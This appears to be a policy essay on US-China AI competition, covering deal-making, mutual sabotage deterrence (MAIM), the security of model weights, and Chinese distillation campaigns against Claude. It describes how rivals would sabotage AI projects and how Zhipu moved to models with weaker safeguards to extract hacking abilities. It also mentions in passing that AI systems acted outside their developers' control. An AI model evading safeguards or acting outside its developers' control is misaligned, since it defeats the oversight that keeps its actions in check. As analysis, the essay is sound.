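In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They still want the United States to use pressure, but as a threat to get a deal that binds both countries. This pressure works only if the United States would ease it once China signed, which a government whose goal is to stay ahead would find hard to promise.

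Official reactions in China have been hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Such statements are partly bargaining, and a government that privately dreaded a long American lead might say the same. They are still poor evidence that Beijing is ready to accept restraint without getting something specific in return.

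The follower also has to believe that the lead will matter. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that it will in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that economies and armies took decades to absorb earlier general-purpose technologies. A Chinese government that expected AI to spread this slowly would not give up much to avoid being two years behind. Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI systems start improving themselves quickly, which he allows is possible. But Anthropic's leverage still depends on Beijing having a forecast similar to Anthropic's, because the follower will act on its own forecast.

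Ding adds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, particularly if inspectors later need features built into chips to check an agreement. He accepts that the controls might be justified anyway, but faults Anthropic for not acknowledging the harm to cooperation.

The two governments have started talking without waiting for a lead of 12 months. They planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw a possible opening because AI was advancing faster and some systems had recently acted outside their developers' control. In November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Shared alarm seems to have been enough to start talks, but a larger lead might still help in negotiating a limit on development,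 which would require far more of either side than a hotline does.

### Anthropic's interest in the answer

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accuses it of trying to belittle Chinese competitors, weaken them through the US government and win customers abroad. The newspaper points out that Anthropic charges dozens of times as much as DeepSeek for the same amount of output. As a Chinese state newspaper, it has its own interest in the dispute, but the price gap gives Anthropic a reason to want cheaper rivals held back. Karpf (2026), an American critic of the industry, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

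Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said the company was the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. This policy presumably lost Anthropic some customers, which suggests that its fear of the Chinese government is sincere. But chip controls and action against distillation would help Anthropic commercially whether or not they led to an agreement with China, so its support for them is weak evidence that they would lead to one.

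## The argument for stopping criminals but not rival superpowers

Levin and Anthropic want American developers to protect their best models from all thieves, while Habryka is unsure that locking out other major powers would help. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a middle position, in which developers should defend against terrorists while superpowers restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

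They consider it implausible that a developer could stop a superpower from stealing its models. They recommend moderate security, aimed at terrorists and at insiders who might leak a model for ideological reasons. If capable AI hackers and virologists spread widely, people with few resources could cause a catastrophe. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government, which has a country to lose, but it does little to deter a group that wants mass death.

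James Fearon, a political scientist, ranks the dangers similarly in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He worries slightly less about states using AI to make biological or chemical weapons than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents, because states have to fear retaliation and keep their own populations from getting sick. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and thinks the United States and China might do the same with AI-assisted biology and chemistry.

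### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It is based on fear of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had such a system might be able to disable other countries' nuclear weapons, or it might lose control of the system. Its rivals could not rule out either outcome, so they would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

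The rivals' spies would first find out how far the project had got and where it was weak. The rivals could then sabotage it secretly, for example by degrading a training run. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down. A government that expected this would have less reason to start the project, since its rivals would probably wreck it before it succeeded.

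Rivals would not attack every AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives "intelligence recursion" as the clearest trigger for an attack. The term means AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own, rather than helping human researchers.

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage an AI project before anyone can use it, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack after it happens. The threat of sabotage can therefore work even if the victim never learns who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

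### What rivals need to see, and whether they need a copy

The scheme relies on espionage throughout. A government that cannot tell whether a rival has started a recursion must either ignore the danger or attack on suspicion. With better information, it can choose its targets and recognize when no attack is needed. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways others could see as a drastic escalation. They think a hidden and heavily protected race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation".

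It is less clear how stealing a model fits into the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues list stolen weights alongside covert sabotage. A defender of the scheme explained why in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The commenter wrote that taking the weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two states. The commenter wanted states to preserve their mutual vulnerability even as developers learned to make their projects harder to spy on or steal from.

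This amounts to a deliberate limit on security. If the only problem with security that could stop a superpower were that it is implausible, a developer should still get as close to it as it can afford. But if such security is dangerous, the developer should stop short of it even when someone else offers to pay.

Hendrycks and Khoja give one reason to think that stopping rival superpowers from stealing models could be dangerous. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the gap in capabilities is what matters, and that China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. China would therefore have less reason to attack if it could steal a good enough American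 model.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see the same danger in a secure leader but want states to agree not to build superintelligence. They argue against the proposal that the United States should race for it in a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb. For the sake of argument, they accept the project's supporters' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about surviving.

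On those assumptions, other nuclear powers would see the American project as a threat to their existence. They may keep pace by stealing from it, or attack it if espionage doesn't work. Better security therefore replaces the risk of theft with the risk of attack. It could also make an attack easier, because strict secrecy tends to concentrate a project in a few places.

The United States could avoid the dilemma if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide its progress, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone can hide such a large project. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they could win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Even a winner could lose control of the system, or the few people in charge of it could gain overwhelming power at home.

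Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative numbers give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (This reads their table with the column player's payoff first, as their text requires. Read the usual way, holding back would always be better.)

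A state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at p expects a payoff of 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. It should hold back if p is above one ninth (about 11%). In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, any doubt that the rival would hold back was enough to justify racing. Here, a state can be almost 90% sure that its rival will race and still do better by holding back. That is why Katzke and Futerman think checks on an agreement need not be perfect.

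The low threshold depends on restraint being worth five times as much as winning alone. A government that valued winning alone at 9 instead of 2 would need even odds that its rival would hold back. Supporters of a race presumably value it that highly, although Katzke and Futerman argue that they should not, given the risk of war and of losing control.

Theft lowers the threshold further. Suppose a state that holds back can steal the racer's model with probability q, and a successful theft leaves each state with a payoff of 1, as if both had raced. The threshold is then (1 − q)/9, which is 5.6% when theft succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds. Katzke and Futerman don't make this calculation, but it fits their argument, since a state that can copy the winner has less to fear from being alone in keeping a promise.

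### A copy gained or an original lost

Theft and sabotage both shrink a lead, but sabotage leaves more time for negotiation and safety work. Suppose the leader is 8 months from superintelligence and its rival is 20 months away. If the rival steals a model that saves it 12 months, both are 8 months away. If it instead sets the leader back 12 months by sabotage, both are 20 months away.

If the rival manages both theft and sabotage, it will be 8 months away and the leader 20, so they will have changed places. A leader vulnerable to both might therefore see a theft as preparation for sabotage and strike first.

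Theft also does not address the fear of losing control of an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to stop a project whose AI might escape its makers' control or help them conquer the world. A stolen copy guards against conquest by restoring the balance of power, but it doubles the number of governments that might lose control.

The two threats can even undermine each other. A rival that is confident of stealing the finished model has little reason to risk war by wrecking it, and would rather the leader kept working. The leader may realize this and carry on. Wildeford and Delaney come close to this point when they give theft as one reason to doubt the scheme. They think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted one, so the United States might never get far enough ahead to frighten it into an attack. The scheme's defender agreed that a gap sure to stay small would give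 states less reason to attack, but added that if AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability.

Theft and sabotage both reduce the leader's hopes of winning alone, but theft hastens the arrival of superintelligence while sabotage delays it. Anyone who wants mutual vulnerability mainly to gain time should prefer developers to be vulnerable to sabotage but secure against theft.

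### Would the threat work?

Most published criticism of the scheme concerns the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a response. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the scheme's proponents admit.

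Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. This is a fair answer about where the line is, but a weaker one about how to tell whether a rival has crossed it. A power failure is obvious, but a country may not notice that a foreign company's AI systems have stopped needing human researchers.

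*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the proposed solution to this is circular. The solution relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, which other states can see. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react, and that their inspections could support earlier lines too.

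MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of those it could have hit. In war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a state gains little by giving in, because stopping its project leaves it about as badly off as having the project destroyed.

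Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would race at all costs if it expected its rivals to respond this strongly. Even if one did, they argue, it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. The scheme would then still be useful because it would slow the race, even without preventing it.

The most serious objection is that the scheme could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from racing to superintelligence and that they only propose to manage it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives them some support. In his simplest model of the American and Chinese race, both sides sabotage each other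 even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the situation less stable.

However, governments may not be in that situation yet. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that he sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing expects a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. If he is right, announcing that a fast AI project justifies an attack would spread the fear of such a defeat, which the scheme relies on.

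Fearon goes further and rejects the premise that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence. He argues that a disarming first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in thousands of steps nobody could rehearse, and that the defender could add decoys. If he is right, Chinese leaders have less reason to sabotage an American project, and one of the assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* is wrong. But those leaders would act on their own beliefs, and Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were impossible.

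Mazarr's alternative is nearly the reverse of MAIM. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse, hide and harden its own so that an attack would fail. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because each side's weapons could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first its policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr still wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, which will be harder if China hides its projects too.

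### Letting in governments and nobody else

RAND's security scale has separate levels for criminals and for the strongest states, so a developer could in theory aim for a level between them, though it is harder to choose which attackers get in.

Insiders are the first difficulty. The checks that would catch an employee leaking a model out of conviction would also catch some who work for Chinese intelligence. A ceiling on security would also have to keep moving. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI could transform both cyberattack and cyberdefence. If attacks became easier, criminals could soon do what only states can do now, and a developer that had kept its security at the old level would be open to both.

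Once a state steals a model, that copy is only as safe as the state's own security. A terrorist group that couldn't break into OpenAI might steal the same model from a Russian or Chinese laboratory. Preventing this requires each superpower to guard its stolen copies well, which gives rivals a reason to help each other with security against small groups. In Root's models, too, shared risks such as proliferation can create conditions for cooperation.

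The leader would also have trouble convincing anyone that the ceiling was real, because it could improve its security secretly and its rivals would find out only when they failed to steal something. Few American politicians would want to defend a policy of leaving AI developers vulnerable to Chinese spies.

Deterrence by sabotage does not require leaving the weights open to theft, though. Rivals only have to be able to see a project and disable it. A developer could guard its weights as strictly as possible while its government disclosed where the data centres were and what they were used for, and kept them above ground. That would keep the models from both terrorists and superpowers while leaving rivals able to interfere. It would do less for a country like Russia, which would lose its chance of catching up by theft, and it would not reassure anyone who thought sabotage would fail.

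The ceiling on security would change little for now, because OpenAI and Anthropic are at best just secure enough to stop criminals. Even a developer that wanted to remain vulnerable to theft by superpowers would have to improve its security first.

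## How quickly distillation and imitation erase a lead

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so most of the evidence on how fast a lead shrinks comes from distillation. Chinese companies have trained models on the answers of American models since at least late 2024, and their best models now match American models that are only a few months old. Copying may be one reason, but a rival can also catch up by reading published research or by working out for itself how to do something that another company has shown to be possible.

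### How one model learns from another

Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals, introduced distillation in 2015. At the time, Quanta Magazine recounts, researchers often ran many models together to get better results. This was cumbersome and expensive, so the three wanted to put what all the models had learned into a single one. Developers now routinely use the method to make smaller versions of their own models, a practice *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes as a staple of the industry.

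Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible token a probability before choosing one. Someone with full access to the teacher can train the student to match all of these probabilities. At each position in the text, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

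The sum covers every token v the model could write, where p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S(v) is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. If the teacher gives a photograph of a husky a 25% chance of showing a wolf and almost no chance of showing a bus, the student learns that huskies look more like wolves than like buses.

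A company that buys access to a rival's model usually gets only text, without the probabilities behind it. It collects a large set of prompts, records the rival model's answers, and fine-tunes its own model on them (trains it further on these new examples). The loss at each position is −log p_S(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote and p_S(w) is the probability the student gave it. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. Averaged over many answers, this loss matches the first formula, so a copier can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more answers.

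A student model learns little about hard problems from bare answers, since the answer to a difficult maths problem may be a single number that doesn't show how to reach it. A written-out solution, or chain of thought, can be thousands of tokens long, and the student learns from each of them. Training on these solutions also prepares the student for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model has to succeed sometimes in order to improve. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks frontier models' outputs are most helpful for this preparation, as a cheap way to get a model started on reasoning.

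In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning a small Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American maths competition, compared with 47% for the same Qwen model given extensive reinforcement learning instead. But the researchers thought that progress beyond the teacher model might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

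Chinese researchers outside the big companies also want to copy models' reasoning above all. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes papers from 2024 to 2026 that document a deliberate effort to distil it. American developers therefore try to keep their models' full reasoning private. Claude, for example, now shows users a summary, which is less useful for training. Copiers have still obtained some of the full reasoning, so Anthropic has added further protections.

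Distillation copies a teacher model's behaviour on the kinds of task the copier asks about. The answers reveal little about the teacher's architecture, training data or training methods, so distillation is a poor way to steal algorithmic insights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the teacher's protections against misuse don't transfer either, but that dangerous abilities can. In the company's own research, the report says, distilled models gained biological and cyber abilities even from conversations that hardly touched on those subjects.

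### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distil their models. Lawfare reports that Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic has given much larger numbers in three disclosures.

| Disclosure | Company | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
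| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
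| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), covered more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers who ran large networks of accounts. DeepSeek collected Claude's answers and also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, using the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning.

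Anthropic made the accusation against Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates to 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic described almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and the largest known attack of its kind on the company (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). By September Anthropic was attributing five times as many exchanges to Alibaba. It also said another company, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

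These numbers overstate how much training data the companies got. The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts also come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

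But some of the evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes from sources other than their American competitors. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and finds increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but it breaks the American companies' terms of use.

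Copying can begin almost as soon as a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Chinese models still trail American ones by months, slow access to the American models does not explain the gap.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

In their 8 September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They base this on the size and sophistication of the campaigns, in which six companies took billions of tokens over millions of exchanges.

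That shows how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped them. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure would total 1.5 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of that. But the Qwen experiment took only 800,000 examples, so a small amount of the right data can matter a great deal.

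Some of the agencies' details also cannot be right as written. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of release dates, which puts several of the twelve later than that:

| Model named as a source for V3 and R1 | Release date |
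|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

None of these could have helped to train the original V3 or R1, and the last three came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December, by which time all five were available. If so, their list may be accurate and only the dates wrong, but most of the list would be irrelevant to the R1 that surprised American developers in January 2025.

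The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 on 16 July, at most about six weeks later. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it must have designed K3, and almost certainly done most of the training, before Fable was available. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the claim. It mentions a single distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence.

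The companies rarely issue detailed denials, but DeepSeek's researchers did answer the accusation about R1. During peer review of their paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, they said that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages, which can include AI-generated text. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

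Independent researchers mostly think the agencies exaggerate. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the American institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought they probably came from a small team that much of the company did not know about, but he saw much broader use by Moonshot and MiniMax. Beren strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially if the companies lost access to American models.

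Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers, including the three that Anthropic accused of distillation in February. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he objects to treating distillation as something all of China does, when the accusation covered only three developers out of many. That objection is weaker now that Anthropic and the agencies have named eight companies between them.

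Anthropic's own claim is more moderate than the agencies'. It wrote in February that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Neither side has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without data from American models, which would settle the matter. Until someone does, the evidence supports calling distillation a common and useful part of the later stages of training, but not the main source of Chinese progress.

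### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American, and Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found a similar gap. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

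| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, hacking ability, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
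| UK AISI, in Clark | The same, through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

Analysts also express the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October, though the newspaper is state-owned. A percentage gap on a benchmark doesn't measure how long a rival needs to catch up, since the last few points may be the hardest.

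Measuring the lag in months has problems too. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American model's score exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the American models, and each method gives a different lag.

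*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives Kimi K3 a score of 158 on Epoch's index, against 163 for Fable 5. K3's score is close to those on Epoch's list for GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), released a little over four months before K3, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released just under three months before. All of these scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 is about 155 to 166.

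K3 may have been a high point for China. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens after American companies make copying harder, that will be better evidence of distillation's value than the size of the distillation campaigns. However, tighter chip controls at the same time would make the cause hard to identify.

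### R1 and the limits of copying

DeepSeek R1 is a better example of a company quickly reproducing an American competitor's advance than of one copying its model, though it is often cited for the latter. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could learn to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek could not collect it from ordinary answers. DeepSeek's paper describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Its base model may have picked up some American models' output from the web, but this training did not require o1's reasoning. DeepSeek mainly needed to know that the approach could work, and OpenAI revealed that by releasing o1.

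The index also suggests that distillation could not keep the gap closed. According to SCSP's rough readings of Epoch's chart, the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind in September 2023 and only 3 points behind after R1's release in January 2025. By November 2025 it was about 9 points behind again. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek was already distilling American models in late 2024, and several other companies had joined in by late 2025. The gap might have grown more without distillation, but a company can distil a rival's models for a year and still lose ground.

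SCSP, which is worried about distillation, gives the same caution about periods when the gap shrinks. It accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and notes that benchmark scores cannot distinguish those advances from the effects of copying.

### What made Kimi K3 good

K3's release in July 2026 alarmed many Americans. As recently as April, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 then beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Moonshot also promised to publish the weights.

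Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such tasks, which reached step 11.

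The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. A company can collect coding answers from Claude in bulk, but Claude's safeguards block much of the dangerous cyber work, so a model trained on its answers would learn less of it. The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for the test, which a company copying those models can't do. This explanation fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu, which first tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to models it thought had weaker ones. Safeguards against misuse may therefore also protect a developer's lead.

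But K3's uneven results don't prove that Moonshot copied much. The company may have worked harder on coding, which customers pay for. Its researchers could also have learned a good deal without copying any model. Moonshot says K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 because of changes to its architecture and better data and training methods. Lambert traces one of the architectural changes, a more efficient way of handling long texts, to Gated Delta Networks, published in late 2024, and to earlier published research. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he concludes that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He puts the American lead after K3 at three to five months.

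Lambert supports open models, which probably makes him more sympathetic to Moonshot, but his example is a good one. Nobody can learn an architecture of this kind from a chatbot's answers, and security could not have kept the idea from Moonshot, because its inventors had published it. Alibaba and other companies use similar designs.

Some American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot chose to publish its model, whereas American companies lose control of advances they wanted to keep when Chinese developers train on their models' outputs.

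Developers can also use a rival's model to do research, which the word "distillation" doesn't really cover. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and study new architectures, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If AI models come to do most AI research, access to a rival's model may be worth more for the research it can do than for the training examples it provides.

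### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Chinese developers have done all this with much less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Epoch's estimates of training compute allow a rough check on how much of the catching up ordinary algorithmic progress can explain. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored almost as well, at 148 against 150. If better algorithms still halve the compute needed every eight months, six months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6, which leaves a factor of about seven that needs another explanation.

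Distillation could account for some of this, because a teacher model's answers pass on part of what it learned using its developer's compute. Better-than-average engineering or a focus on the skills that benchmarks test could also contribute. Epoch also calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Lambert offers another explanation, that catching up is cheaper than leading because American developers spend heavily on looking for the next big step, while their rivals can skip the experiments that failed. An open release is enough to give rivals that advantage.

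A shortage of compute still limits what a copier can do. Anthropic argues that companies need advanced chips to distil on a large scale, since they have to train on everything they collect. They also need chips to serve the resulting model, and demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that copiers could not reproduce American models' full capabilities but could sell similar models for less. Such a rival is a serious threat to an American company's prices but a smaller threat to its technical lead.

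### Models that nobody can buy

All of these measurements start from a model's release, so they miss any lead a developer has in unreleased models. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* makes this point about Kimi K2.6. By release dates, K2.6 was only about two months behind Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it in April. The commenter put the real gap at about six months.

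Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. A developer can protect its best model from distillation by keeping it from the public, without any of RAND's level 5 measures, but it gives up the income from selling access.

This makes distillation a weak substitute for theft in the arguments about racing. In the payoff example, the follower either got a copy that put it level with the leader or got nothing. A follower that distills gets some of a released model's abilities, usually several months late, when the leader may already have a better model. In Levin's example, if X had used its automated researcher only inside the company, Y could not have distilled it and would have had to steal the weights.

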